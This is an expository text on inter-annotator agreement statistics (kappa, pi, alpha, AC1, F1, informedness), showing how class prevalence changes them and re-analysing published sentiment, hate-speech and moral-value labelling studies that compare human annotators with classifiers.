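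### When one annotator uses a label more often

Kappa is higher than pi whenever the two annotators use the labels in different proportions, because pi then has the higher expected agreement. With two classes, the gap in expected agreement is half the squared difference between the proportions of items the annotators assign to a given class.

Suppose that A and B both mark 300 of 1,000 messages as harmful, neither marks another 300, and they disagree on the remaining 400. Accuracy is 0.60. The table below changes only who marks the 400 disputed messages:

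| Marked by A only | Marked by B only | A's share | B's share | Pi | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

In the last row, A marks every message that B marks, plus 400 more. Kappa measures how much more the two agree than two guessers would if one marked messages as often as A and the other as often as B. Pi counts the difference between their marking rates as part of the disagreement. If A and B are supposed to apply the same guidelines, a difference that large is a failure to reproduce the labels, and it seems odd to give credit for it. Artstein and Poesio report that Craggs and McGee Wood, following Krippendorff, rejected kappa as a measure of agreement.

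Pi and kappa are usually close in practice. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, one coder labels 30 of 100 dialogue utterances as statements and the other labels 40, which gives a pi of 0.341 and a kappa of 0.348. But they also cite Di Eugenio and Glass, who warn that the choice of coefficient can put the same data on different sides of 0.67, a common threshold for acceptable reliability.

S is never below pi, but it can be above or below kappa. With two classes, kappa exceeds S only when one annotator uses a label for more than half of the items and the other uses it for less than half. In an example from the handbook chapter, the two annotators use a label for 55% and 40% of the items, and kappa is 0.51 while S is 0.50.

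### The same skill at three prevalences

Suppose two people label messages independently, and each is right 95% of the time on harmful and harmless messages alike. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of messages. This figure does not depend on the share of messages that really are harmful (the true prevalence). Gwet proves the same for any two annotators who are each equally accurate on both classes, even if one annotator is more accurate than the other.

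| True prevalence of harm | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (raw agreement) | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| S | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Alpha, pi and kappa | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Class F1, "harmful" | 0.905 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Class F1, "not harmful" | 0.905 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.905 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Share of "harmful" labels that are correct | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

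As harm becomes rarer, accuracy and S stay the same, AC1 rises, and alpha falls almost to zero. F1 for "harmful" falls about as steeply as alpha. Anyone who rejects alpha because of the last column should object to F1 for the rare class for the same reason.

Agreement falls because false marks outnumber correct ones when harmful messages are rare. Out of 10,000 messages at 1% prevalence, 100 are harmful and 9,900 are not. Each annotator correctly marks 95 of the harmful messages and wrongly marks 495 (5%) of the rest, for a total of 590. The annotators make their false marks independently, so these rarely coincide, and both annotators mark only about 115 of the same messages.

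### Is high agreement with low kappa a paradox?

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called it a paradox that two annotators can agree on nearly every item and still have a low kappa. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen’s Kappa* cites their work for kappa's odd behaviour on two-by-two tables. Feinstein and Cicchetti also objected that kappa can rise when annotators use a label in different proportions, as it does in the table with 400 disagreements. Pi and alpha avoid that problem, but like kappa, they fall as the classes become more skewed. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a statistics page hosted by the University of York, says kappa is difficult to interpret partly because it depends on the true class proportions.

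The critics are right that alpha depends on how common harm is in the data. The same two people, labelling with the same skill, have an alpha of 0.81 on one set of messages and 0.14 on another. If harm is more common in one team's data than in another's, nobody can tell from the two alphas alone whether one team is better.

Kappa's defenders reply that the coefficient is supposed to depend on the data. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, argue that critics have exaggerated the problem and that any reasonable measure must depend on prevalence as well as on the agreement rate. When a class is rare, the items vary little, which leaves little for reliable annotators to distinguish. Gwet's equation for pi makes this precise. If both annotators have an error rate of e on each class, and the true prevalence is P, then

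pi = s/[s + e(1 − e)], where s = (1 − 2e)² × P(1 − P)

Here s is the variation in the labels from real differences between messages, and e(1 − e) is the variation from mistakes. With an error rate of 5%, mistakes contribute 0.0475 at every prevalence. Real differences contribute 0.2025 when half of the messages are harmful, 0.0729 when 10% are, and 0.0080 when 1% are, so at 1% most of the variation comes from mistakes.

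The bottom row of the prevalence table supports the defenders. At 1% prevalence, 84% of the "harmful" labels are wrong, so a harm detector trained on one annotator's labels would learn what harm looks like mostly from false alarms. Of the three coefficients, only alpha reflects this problem. The annotators are as skilled as they were at higher prevalence, but their labels are much less useful for finding harm.

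Alpha can be high even when a category is rare. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, makes this point about kappa in general, and one change to the prevalence table confirms it. If prevalence stays at 1% and the annotators still catch 95% of harmful messages, but they wrongly mark only one harmless message in 2,000 instead of one in 20, alpha is 0.90. People who search for rare things need a very low false-alarm rate, and alpha is low when they don't have one. People seem to call this a "paradox" because they expect a coefficient to measure the annotators' skill, when it measures the labels they produced on a particular set of items.

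Accuracy can also change with prevalence even when the annotators' skill doesn't. It stays constant in the prevalence table only because the annotators are equally good on both classes. For the more careful annotators in the last paragraph, raw agreement would be 0.95 if half of the messages were harmful and 0.998 if 1% were.

### The case for AC1

Gwet begins with 125 people whom two raters classify as positive or negative. Both raters call 118 of them positive, and they disagree on the other 7. Agreement is 94.4%, pi is −0.03 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the negative pi counterintuitive and says one should expect these raters to have high reliability. But the raters never agree on a negative, so F1 for that class is 0. Whether they are reliable enough therefore depends on whether the labels will be used to find negatives.

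Gwet's more careful argument defines true reliability as how often the annotators agree on the items left after lucky agreements are removed. Annotators who know the answer to 90% of items and flip a coin for the rest are right 95% of the time, as in the prevalence table. Both know the answer to 0.9² = 81% of items, and at least one of them guesses on the other 19%. Half of those 19% end in a lucky agreement. Removing these leaves 90.5% of the items, so true reliability is 0.81/0.905 = 0.895 at every prevalence. At 1% prevalence, AC1 is 0.89, which is almost exactly right, while pi and kappa are 0.14.

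Gwet simulated labels with a prevalence of 95%, drawing 500 samples for each of several sample sizes from 20 to 100. When both annotators guessed on 5% of items, pi and kappa were on average 32% to 40% too low, S was 4% to 5% too low, and AC1 was within 1% of true reliability. When one annotator guessed on 20% of items, pi and kappa were too low by more than half, and AC1 by about 2%.

These results are correct for coin-flipping annotators and extreme prevalence. AC1 is less accurate in the first column of the prevalence table, where it is 0.81, the same as every other coefficient, and 0.085 below Gwet's true value. The error comes from AC1's estimate of how often annotators guess. At least one annotator guesses on 19% of items at every prevalence, but the formula 4p(1 − p) gives 100% when half of the messages are harmful, 48% at a prevalence of 10% and 22% at 1%. The formula treats evenly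 divided labels as a sign of guessing, although they may come from evenly divided data. The estimate is exactly right only when one class is absent and the annotators have nothing to distinguish.

### AC1 on unrelated labels

Vach and Gerke wrote their critique because AC1 was spreading. Gwet's paper had 3 citations in 2010 and 160 in 2021, and some researchers were criticising others for still using kappa. Their main objection is that the formula for A_e, 2p(1 − p), gives how often two people disagree if they label at random in the same proportions. On the skewed table, random labels would agree on 82% of messages and disagree on 18%, and AC1 subtracts the 18%. As labels become more skewed, random agreement rises and AC1's correction shrinks. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's expected agreement cannot exceed 0.5 even if some annotators label completely at random.

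AC1 can therefore be high when the labels have nothing to do with each other. The next table returns to the annotators who are 95% correct and compares them with two people who use the labels in the same proportions but attach them to messages at random:

| True prevalence | Share marked "harmful" | AC1, 95% correct | AC1, random | Alpha, 95% correct | Alpha, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.810 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
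| 10% | 0.14 | 0.875 | 0.683 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.059 | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.14 | 0 |

At 1% prevalence, skill adds just 0.018 to AC1. Random labelling at that prevalence also scores as high as skilled labelling does at 10%.

Vach and Gerke give a more extreme example, in which two raters each put 90% of items in the same class but never put the same item in the other class. With 1,000 messages, each annotator would mark 100 as harmful, with none in common. This is the lowest agreement possible with those class proportions, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

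AC1 was not designed to detect annotators who mark one message in ten as harmful at random, because Gwet assumes that someone who guesses picks either label with equal probability. But bored or badly instructed annotators who rarely see a harmful message may well guess "not harmful" nearly every time, and a high AC1 does not rule this out.

Vach and Gerke also dispute the simulation. Its true value comes from the framework that Gwet used to derive AC1, so they find it unsurprising that AC1 comes closest. Their objection is fair, but a simulation that defined the true value as the association between the labels would favour kappa for the same reason.

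The verbal scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa creates a more practical problem when it is applied to AC1. The scale calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect", so agreement in the skewed table is moderate by kappa and almost perfect by AC1. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compared the coefficients on personality disorder diagnoses of 67 patients. Vach and Gerke criticise it for applying the kappa scale to AC1, a practice that many later papers copied. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against this practice, but lists AC1's lower sensitivity to prevalence as an advantage.

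### One table fits several guessers

Guggenmoos-Holzmann shows that a two-by-two table does not contain enough information to determine how annotators guess, although each side in this dispute assumes that it knows. In her model, a rater recognises some items and gives them the same label every time, and guesses "positive" on the others with some fixed probability. This leaves three unknowns: the share of items the rater recognises, the share of those that are positive, and the probability of guessing "positive". Labelling every item twice gives only two independent numbers, so a researcher has to assume something about one of the unknowns.

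If guesses are positive as often as recognised items are, kappa gives the share of recognised items. If guesses are coin flips, S does. Guggenmoos-Holzmann takes a rater who recognises 70% of items, with positives making up 20% of all items and recognised negatives 50%, and changes only how the rater guesses:

| Chance of guessing "positive" | Kappa | S |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 7 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
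| 1 in 6 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The kappa values are hers, and the values of S can be calculated from the same tables. Kappa is right in the first row, too low in the second and too high in the third. Gwet's claim that kappa underestimates reliability therefore depends on annotators guessing by coin flip.

The 1% column of the prevalence table has the same ambiguity. Out of 10,000 messages, the annotators both mark 115 as harmful, each marks 475 that the other does not, and neither marks 8,935. Annotators who know nine answers in ten and flip a coin for the rest would produce these counts. So would annotators who recognise only 14% of messages and guess on the other 86%, calling about 6% of those harmful. S estimates the share of messages on which neither annotator guesses as 0.81, which is correct for the first pair, while pi gives 0.14, which is correct for the second. We cannot determine which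 pair is the real one from these four counts alone.

Labelling each item a third time can make it possible to estimate all three unknowns. Guggenmoos-Holzmann describes a pathologist who examined 70 prostate biopsies for cancer on three occasions. Kappa for multiple ratings was 0.79, while the estimated share of recognised biopsies was 0.65. The pathologist seemed to call unclear biopsies positive 18% of the time, whereas 64% of the recognised ones were positive. Kappa's assumption fitted the data poorly, and the coin-flip assumption fitted much worse. However, the standard error on the 0.65 is 0.20, so 70 biopsies are too few to show how far off kappa was. They are better evidence that real guessing need not match the assumptions behind any of the standard coefficients.

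### Powers's objection to kappa for classifiers

In *The Problem with Kappa*, Powers (2012) objects instead that kappa and pi treat both sources of labels alike, even when one is a reference and the other is a classifier. The share of positives in the reference is a fact about the data, while developers can adjust the share in the classifier's output. Powers recommends informedness, which is the recall for positives plus the recall for negatives, minus 1. It is 0 for any kind of guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

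To compare the measures, Powers mixes knowledge with guesswork in known amounts. In one case, 80% of the items are positive, and a classifier knows the answer to 15% of them and guesses on the rest:

| Share of guesses that are positive | Accuracy | F1, positive | Pi | Kappa | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

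Informedness recovers the 15% in both rows. When the guesses lean the wrong way, kappa is about half as large and pi turns negative. Powers concludes that neither coefficient is suitable for classifiers. Pi's negative value is meaningful, since the classifier agrees with the reference less often than would two sources that both assigned labels at random in the pooled proportions. But it would mislead a developer who wants to know how much the classifier has learned.

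Informedness looks excellent on the prevalence table as long as someone knows the true labels:

| True prevalence | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator against the truth: kappa | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| One annotator against the truth: informedness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One annotator against the other: informedness | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Informedness depends only on the annotator's error rates when it is measured against the truth, so it is the measure of skill that kappa's critics want. But it is identical to kappa, and falls with it, when the reference is another annotator who makes the same number of mistakes. Most datasets have fallible reference labels, and when positives are rare, informedness loses its advantage over kappa even if the reference annotator is right 95% of the time.

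Informedness is a stable measure of skill, but it doesn't measure how trustworthy the labels are. At 1% prevalence, an annotator has an informedness of 0.90 but is wrong about 84% of the messages marked harmful. Powers pairs informedness with markedness, which applies the same formula to precision instead of recall. Markedness falls from 0.90 to 0.16. For two equally valid sources, such as two annotators, Powers recommends the Matthews correlation, the geometric mean of informedness and markedness. It equals kappa when both sources use the labels in the same proportions, so both measures are 0.14 for the two annotators at 1% prevalence.

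### A million tables and one benchmark

In *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, Silveira and Siqueira compared a range of agreement coefficients by calculating them on every possible two-by-two table with 1 to 68 items, 1,028,789 tables in all. They judged the G index and AC1 the best measures of agreement and kappa a poor one.

The G index is S, and it was also the benchmark. These are the median correlations with it:

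| Measure | Correlation with S |
|---|---|
| AC1 | 0.993 |
| Pi and alpha | 0.956 |
| Kappa | 0.871 |
| F1 | 0.767 |

On two-by-two tables, S is perfectly correlated with accuracy, so a coefficient's correlation with S is also its correlation with accuracy. The comparison therefore measures how little each coefficient changes the raw agreement rate, and any correction for class balance lowers its score. Accuracy would have scored a perfect 1. Silveira and Siqueira point out the perfect correlation but take it as a further reason to use S as the benchmark. They also chose S because its statistical decisions conflicted least with those of the other coefficients, but that result depends on which coefficients they included. Xie (2013) also used S as the reference when arguing for AC1 over kappa, so the same objection applies.

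The collection of tables is also unusual. It counts every possible table once, even though two competent annotators would never produce most of them. For every table with high agreement, it includes another with equally high disagreement.

The cases that the paper treats as failures show what the benchmark assumes. In one, two raters classify 200 items. Each calls 10 items negative, but no item is called negative by both. S is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89, while pi and kappa are both −0.05, which the paper counts as an error. Artstein's renamed genes are the same situation. In another case, one rater calls 132 of 198 items positive. The other rater calls a third of those positive and a third of the remaining 66, so neither rater's label carries any information about the other's. Kappa is 0. The paper counts this as an error too, because raw agreement is 44% and S is therefore −0.11.

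The paper reliably shows which coefficients behave like accuracy. By its standard, the ideal coefficient would stay at 0.81 in every column of the prevalence table, even as the share of "harmful" labels that are correct falls from 95% to 16%.

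## What did the measures show on 1.6 million labelled tweets?

The choice between accuracy, F1 and alpha can change whether a classifier seems to outperform human annotators, and which of two classifiers seems better. Both happened in the 2016 study by Mozetič and colleagues, who scored annotators and classifiers with the same four measures on tweets in 13 European languages. Their classifiers are long outdated, but they published enough detail to work out why the measures give different results.

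### People and classifiers on the same measures

The tweets date from April 2013 to February 2015. The 83 annotators judged whether each tweet's author felt negative, neutral or positive. They were native speakers of the languages they labelled, except for English.

The 1.6 million figure is a count of labels, so the roughly 15% of tweets with two labels are counted twice. Of the about 1.44 million distinct tweets, only 55,574 have labels from two different people, and 62% of those are in Polish or English. Five languages had only one annotator each, so they have no score for agreement between people. The study also covers Italian Facebook comments and two sets of English tweets, one about Dow Jones stocks and one about environmental issues.

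The four measures are accuracy, F1 averaged over negative and positive only, interval alpha, and "accuracy within 1", which counts only confusions of negative with positive as errors. A classifier could score perfectly on this last measure by calling every tweet neutral, but it is still useful because it shows how many disagreements are between negative and positive.

Mozetič and colleagues chose interval alpha after checking whether annotators treat the labels as ordered. Interval alpha is higher than nominal alpha exactly when negative–positive clashes make up a smaller share of disagreements than they would if labels were paired at random. It was 18% higher on average, excluding the poorly labelled Albanian and Spanish data. This is good evidence that annotators treat the labels as ordered, but it also means the study's alphas can't be compared directly with nominal ones.

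The researchers compared five kinds of support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes in a space of word features, and a simpler Naive Bayes classifier. They trained each classifier on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had used every tenth for testing. Most of their results come from a support vector machine with two boundaries, one between negative tweets and the rest and one between positive tweets and the rest. It ranked first of the six classifiers on F1 and fourth on alpha, although the differences among the top classifiers were not statistically significant.

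### Why English, Albanian and Dow Jones tweets score so differently

These are the scores for pairs of annotators, with the class shares of each whole dataset:

| Dataset | Shares (negative, neutral, positive) | Accuracy | Accuracy within 1 | F1 | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.259, 0.456, 0.285 | 0.675 | 0.966 | 0.675 | 0.613 |
| Albanian | 0.153, 0.354, 0.493 | 0.401 | 0.883 | 0.408 | 0.126 |
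| Dow Jones | 0.119, 0.682, 0.198 | 0.749 | 0.986 | 0.502 | 0.438 |

The English scores are close together because two large effects nearly cancel out. If the doubly labelled tweets have the same class mix as the whole dataset, the agreement expected by chance is 0.356, and correcting for it lowers 0.675 to (0.675 − 0.356)/(1 − 0.356), or about 0.50. Giving credit for near misses then raises the score again, because only 3.4% of tweets received both a negative and a positive label, whereas pairing labels at random would give 14.8%.

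Each clash counts as 4 instead of 1, so the average squared distance is 0.325 + 3 × 0.034 = 0.427, compared with 1.087 for random pairs. Interval alpha is therefore 1 − 0.427/1.087 = 0.61, which matches the published 0.613 to two decimal places.

The Albanian annotators did little better than chance. Their expected agreement is 0.392, so an accuracy of 0.401 corresponds to a nominal alpha of about 0.02. Their F1 of 0.408 is not far above its chance level of 0.323, which is the mean share of negative and positive labels. Interval alpha is a little higher than nominal alpha because pairs of labels with one negative and one positive were somewhat less common than they would be if labels were random. Agreement on Albanian is about 60% of agreement on English by accuracy or F1, but about a fifth by alpha.

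The Dow Jones tweets have the highest accuracy of the three because most are neutral. But the label shares in the table would give an interval alpha of 0.53, above the published 0.438, so the doubly labelled tweets probably had a different mix. The other scores imply that about 13% of all labels were negative or positive ones on tweets that the second annotator labelled differently. For F1 to be 0.50, negative and positive labels together must make up about 27% of the total, which leaves 73% neutral. That mix also gives an interval alpha of 0.44.

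Under this estimate, F1 for neutral is about 0.84, which raises accuracy but not the F1 in the table. Correcting for chance lowers 0.749 to about 0.41. Giving credit for near misses adds only 0.03 because so many labels are neutral.

### Tweets with and without emojis

No assumption about class mix is necessary for one division of the data. Kralj Novak, Smailović and colleagues (2015), in *Sentiment of Emojis*, published full coincidence matrices for the tweets that two people labelled, separated by whether the tweet contained an emoji. The matrices give every measure exactly:

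| | With emojis | Without emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 3,547 | 52,027 |
| Share of neutral labels | 0.279 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy | 0.641 | 0.583 |
| F1, mean of negative and positive | 0.698 | 0.598 |
| F1, neutral | 0.455 | 0.559 |
| Nominal alpha | 0.427 | 0.363 |
| Interval alpha | 0.597 | 0.495 |

Kralj Novak and colleagues report that annotators agree more on tweets with emojis than on those without, as measured by accuracy, F1 and interval alpha. Their F1 omits the neutral class, where the score is 0.10 lower for tweets with emojis. Most of that drop occurs because a smaller share of those tweets is labelled neutral. After correction for chance, agreement on whether a tweet is neutral is 0.24 with emojis and 0.26 without, so emojis seem to help annotators recognise feelings but not their absence.

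Language may explain part of the emoji effect. If the researchers chose tweets for double labelling without regard to emojis, about two thirds of the doubly labelled emoji tweets were English, compared with a fifth of the others. English had the highest alpha between annotators of any language in the study.

### Does the classifier beat the annotators?

Eleven datasets have scores for both a classifier and pairs of annotators. The classifier is ahead on accuracy in seven of them, on F1 in six and on interval alpha in five. In four datasets the verdict depends on the measure, and these are the clearest three:

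| Dataset | Source | Accuracy | Accuracy within 1 | F1 | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Annotators | 0.614 | 0.940 | 0.666 | 0.571 |
| Polish | Classifier | 0.626 | 0.890 | 0.677 | 0.528 |
| Slovenian | Annotators | 0.597 | 0.975 | 0.542 | 0.485 |
| Slovenian | Classifier | 0.538 | 0.935 | 0.553 | 0.443 |
| Spanish | Annotators | 0.451 | 0.829 | 0.423 | 0.121 |
| Spanish | Classifier | 0.531 | 0.886 | 0.386 | 0.110 |

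The Polish classifier makes errors slightly less often than the annotators disagree, but it confuses negative with positive on 11% of tweets, while the annotators disagree in that way on 6%. Correction for chance has little to do with the reversal, since nominal alpha, estimated from the published scores, would be about 0.42 for the classifier and 0.41 for the annotators. Which of them did better depends on whether calling a negative tweet positive is a worse mistake than calling it neutral, as it usually is for someone tracking public opinion.

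The Slovenian classifier scores higher than the annotators only on F1, and the class shares explain why. The method used for the Dow Jones tweets gives a neutral share of about 53% for the annotators' labels, but only 41% for the labels from the classifier and its reference. With fewer neutral labels, the chance level of F1 over negative and positive rises from about 0.23 to 0.29, while the classifier's F1 is only 0.011 higher than the annotators'. On neutral tweets, the annotators score about 0.65 and the classifier about 0.52.

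On the Spanish tweets, the classifier's accuracy is 0.08 higher than the annotators'. About half of the reference labels are positive, so a classifier that labelled every tweet positive would have an accuracy of about 0.50, close to 0.531.

### Two models on environmental tweets

A change of measure can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Mozetič and colleagues trained one model on about 20,000 environmental tweets, then applied their general English model, trained on about 90,000 tweets of all kinds, to the same task:

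| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy within 1 | F1 | Interval alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 0.604 | 0.965 | 0.344 | 0.243 |
| Environmental | 0.556 | 0.985 | 0.429 | 0.397 |

About 60% of the environmental labels are neutral. A model that labelled every tweet neutral would therefore have an accuracy of about 0.60, the same as the general model, but an alpha just below 0.

The average squared distance from the reference is almost equal for the two models, at 0.50 for the general one and 0.49 for the environmental one. But the distance expected from random pairing, calculated from the published alphas, is 0.66 for the general model and 0.81 for the environmental one, which indicates that the general model answered "neutral" more often. On nominal alpha, the two would be roughly level at 0.2. Chance correction therefore cancels the general model's lead in accuracy, and the general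 model falls behind on the published alpha because it confuses negative with positive more often.

Mozetič and colleagues conclude that accuracy is misleading for this kind of task, and they are right if the goal is to find opinions in the tweets. Someone who cared only about the share of correct answers would prefer the general model, but could do about as well without a model.

### How firm are the reversals?

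The annotators and the classifiers did not face quite the same test. Annotator scores come from the doubly labelled tweets, while classifier scores come from the whole dataset, where about 86% of tweets have a single label. When a tweet had two labels, the researchers usually merged them into one reference label. Neutral and negative became negative, and neutral and positive became positive. Negative and positive became neutral, although neither annotator had chosen it. (They did not merge labels for the Facebook comments or the Dow Jones tweets.)

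Some of the doubly labelled samples are also small. On the Dow Jones tweets, the classifier's alpha of 0.475 is higher than the annotators' 0.438, which comes from 3,840 doubly labelled tweets. In a later period, with 19,720 such tweets, the annotators' alpha was 0.482. The classifier's higher score may therefore be due more to which tweets people labelled twice than to the classifier itself.

The study gives margins of error only for alpha. The alpha intervals for annotators and classifier do not overlap in either Polish or Slovenian, so the annotators' lead on alpha is fairly secure. For F1, a rough calculation that treats tweets as independent gives the Slovenian annotators a 95% margin of about 0.015, which is larger than the classifier's lead of 0.011. The margins for Polish are about 0.006 for accuracy and 0.007 for F1, smaller than the classifier's leads of 0.012 and 0.011.

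Even the classifier's lead on F1 in Polish may come from the test procedure. In *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?* (2018), Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues compared cross-validation estimates with performance on later tweets. The procedure from the 2016 study overestimated Polish F1 by a median of 0.013, slightly more than the classifier's lead. Over all languages, it overestimated alpha by 0.009 and F1 by 0.008.

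In all 138 tests on later tweets in the 2018 results, F1 was higher than interval alpha, by between 0.02 and 0.31. The largest gaps were in Spanish and Albanian, where performance was close to chance. The choice of measure also affected the study's main finding. Cross-validation on randomly shuffled tweets was significantly worse than the two best procedures when the researchers measured error in alpha, but the same kind of test on F1 showed no significant differences.

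### Newer models and hate speech

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Sentiment Classifiers* (2020), Robnik-Šikonja, Reba and Mozetič tested neural language models on the same tweets. Multilingual BERT, pretrained on 104 languages, scored 0.68 in English and 0.70 in Polish on both accuracy and F1. A version pretrained on Croatian, Slovene and English scored 0.61 on accuracy and 0.60 on F1 in Slovene. All of these scores are higher than the 2016 scores for annotators, though only barely in English.

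The paper describes alpha as more appropriate but reports only accuracy and F1, because F1 is customary and usually correlates well with alpha. It therefore doesn't show whether the new models also outscored people on alpha, the measure on which the Polish and Slovenian classifiers had fallen short. Reporting both accuracy and F1 did reveal one failure. In Bulgarian, which was not in its pretraining data, the three-language model had an accuracy of 0.45 but an F1 of 0.00. Neutral tweets make up 46% of the Bulgarian data, so the model was probably labelling nearly every tweet neutral.

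Members of the group later moved on to hate speech, with four ordered classes: acceptable, inappropriate, offensive and violent. Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues (2021), in *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech*, collected two labels for each of 60,000 Slovenian tweets. Cinelli, Pelicon and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of online hate and misinformation*, did the same for about 70,000 Italian YouTube comments. This avoids the small doubly labelled samples of 2016, and Evkoski and colleagues deliberately kept the disagreements instead of forcing a single correct label. Both studies used versions of alpha that take the order of the classes into account:

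| Data | Source | Accuracy | Alpha (ordered) | F1, acceptable | F1, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian tweets | Annotators | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Slovenian tweets | Model | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Italian comments | Annotators | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Italian comments | Model | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.39 |

In both languages the model scores slightly higher than the annotators on accuracy and slightly lower on alpha. Neither study gives margins of error for these differences. The gap on violent posts is much larger, but it barely affects accuracy because such posts are rare. The Slovenian model classed only about 0.15% of original tweets as violent. Evkoski and colleagues therefore merged the three unacceptable classes into one, for which the model's F1 is 0.71 and the annotators' is 0.75.

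The Italian study also shows accuracy and alpha moving in opposite directions for the same eight annotators. Cinelli and colleagues selected the training comments to include plenty of hate speech and drew the evaluation comments at random. From the training set to the evaluation set, the annotators' accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.82, while alpha fell from 0.59 to 0.56. Their F1 rose from 0.86 to 0.90 for acceptable comments but fell from 0.63 to 0.57 for offensive ones and from 0.63 to 0.55 for violent ones. Acceptable comments were more common in the random sample, so they counted for more in accuracy, while agreement on hateful comments fell.

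## When does a classifier match or beat human annotators?

A comparison between a classifier and human annotators is fair only if researchers score both with the same measure, on the same items and against the same reference labels. Many published comparisons break at least one of these conditions, and breaking any of them can make a classifier score higher than people who label better than it does.

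### F1 for the model, kappa for the people

GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.55 at finding moral values in Reddit posts, while the people who had labelled the posts had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.36. Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi (2025) use these two numbers in *Underperformance or Pluralism* to show that such a pair is not enough to judge whether the model did well. For a single moral value, the annotators' F1 among themselves is p + (1 − p)pi, where p is the value's share of the labels. If their pi is 0.36, their F1 is 0.42 when the value makes up 10% of the labels, 0.55 when it makes up 30% and 0.68 when it makes up 50%, so the model could be ahead of them, level with them or behind them.

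Bulla and colleagues propose F1-kappa, a common scale for annotators and models. They remove one annotator and average the labels of the others, so a post marked by two of the other four gets a reference value of 0.5. They calculate the removed annotator's precision, recall and F1 against these averages, and repeat this for every annotator. They average the F1 scores and apply the standard correction for chance. To score the model, they replace the removed annotator's labels with the model's and keep the same reference.

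With two annotators and one class, the reference is the other annotator's label, and F1-kappa equals Cohen's kappa, as in the earlier correction of F1 for chance. Like kappa, F1-kappa also depends on class balance. Bulla and colleagues found no such dependence in their simulations, but their simulated annotators guess in the same proportions as the true labels, which keeps kappa constant. If the annotators had a fixed error rate instead, F1-kappa would fall as the class became rarer.

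On this scale GPT-4 scores 0.48 and the annotators 0.43. GPT-4 is ahead on all five pairs of values, by 0.02 or 0.03 on authority, care and fairness and by about 0.15 on loyalty and purity. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences. GPT-4 also came out ahead in an earlier study that used plain F1 and held out one annotator at a time, so the chance correction did not produce the ranking. The comparison is fair because the model and each person were scored against the same remaining annotators.

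### The same skill on different items

The Slovenian tweet classifier had a higher F1 than its annotators partly because its test data had fewer neutral labels. A difference in class mix can also distort a comparison based on alpha. In the earlier example, annotators who are right 95% of the time have an alpha of 0.81 on a balanced sample and 0.61 on one with 10% harmful messages. If researchers tested these annotators on the balanced sample and an equally skilled model on the other, the model's alpha would be 0.20 lower.

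*Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* (Goh, Cai and colleagues, 2020) compared students with a support vector machine at assigning grant abstracts to 19 evaluation panels. The undergraduates and the classifier learned from the same training abstracts. Every test set had 13 abstracts from each panel, so Cohen's expected agreement is 1/19 however unevenly a student or the classifier uses the panels. Accuracy and kappa therefore rank the students and the classifier in the same order.

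The classifier's F1 was 2 to 15 standard errors above the students' average, although the top 5% of students beat it in some cases. The reference label for each proposal was the panel that had evaluated it, and applicants had made the first choice of panel themselves. The classifier was therefore better than the average student at predicting the panel, but this does not necessarily mean a better understanding of the science.

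### One annotator or a majority as the reference

Suppose half of the items are positive and annotators are right 90% of the time on both classes, with independent mistakes. Two annotators agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. A perfect classifier agrees with a single annotator on 90% of items, because it agrees whenever the annotator is right. The majority vote of three annotators is right when at least two of them are, so a perfect classifier agrees with it on 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of items.

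| Source | Reference | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Another annotator | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Perfect classifier | One annotator | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Perfect classifier | Majority of three | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| Classifier, 90% correct | One annotator | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Classifier, 90% correct | Majority of three | 0.878 | 0.755 |
| Annotator | Majority of three, including that annotator | 0.91 | 0.82 |

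The classifier that is 90% correct is as good as each annotator, but its score of 0.878 against the majority looks better than the 0.82 between annotators. Even a classifier that is right on only 84% of items would reach 0.82 against the majority, although it makes about 60% more mistakes than each annotator. A classifier can therefore exceed inter-annotator agreement without being better than the annotators. The last row is biased in the annotators' favor, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority.

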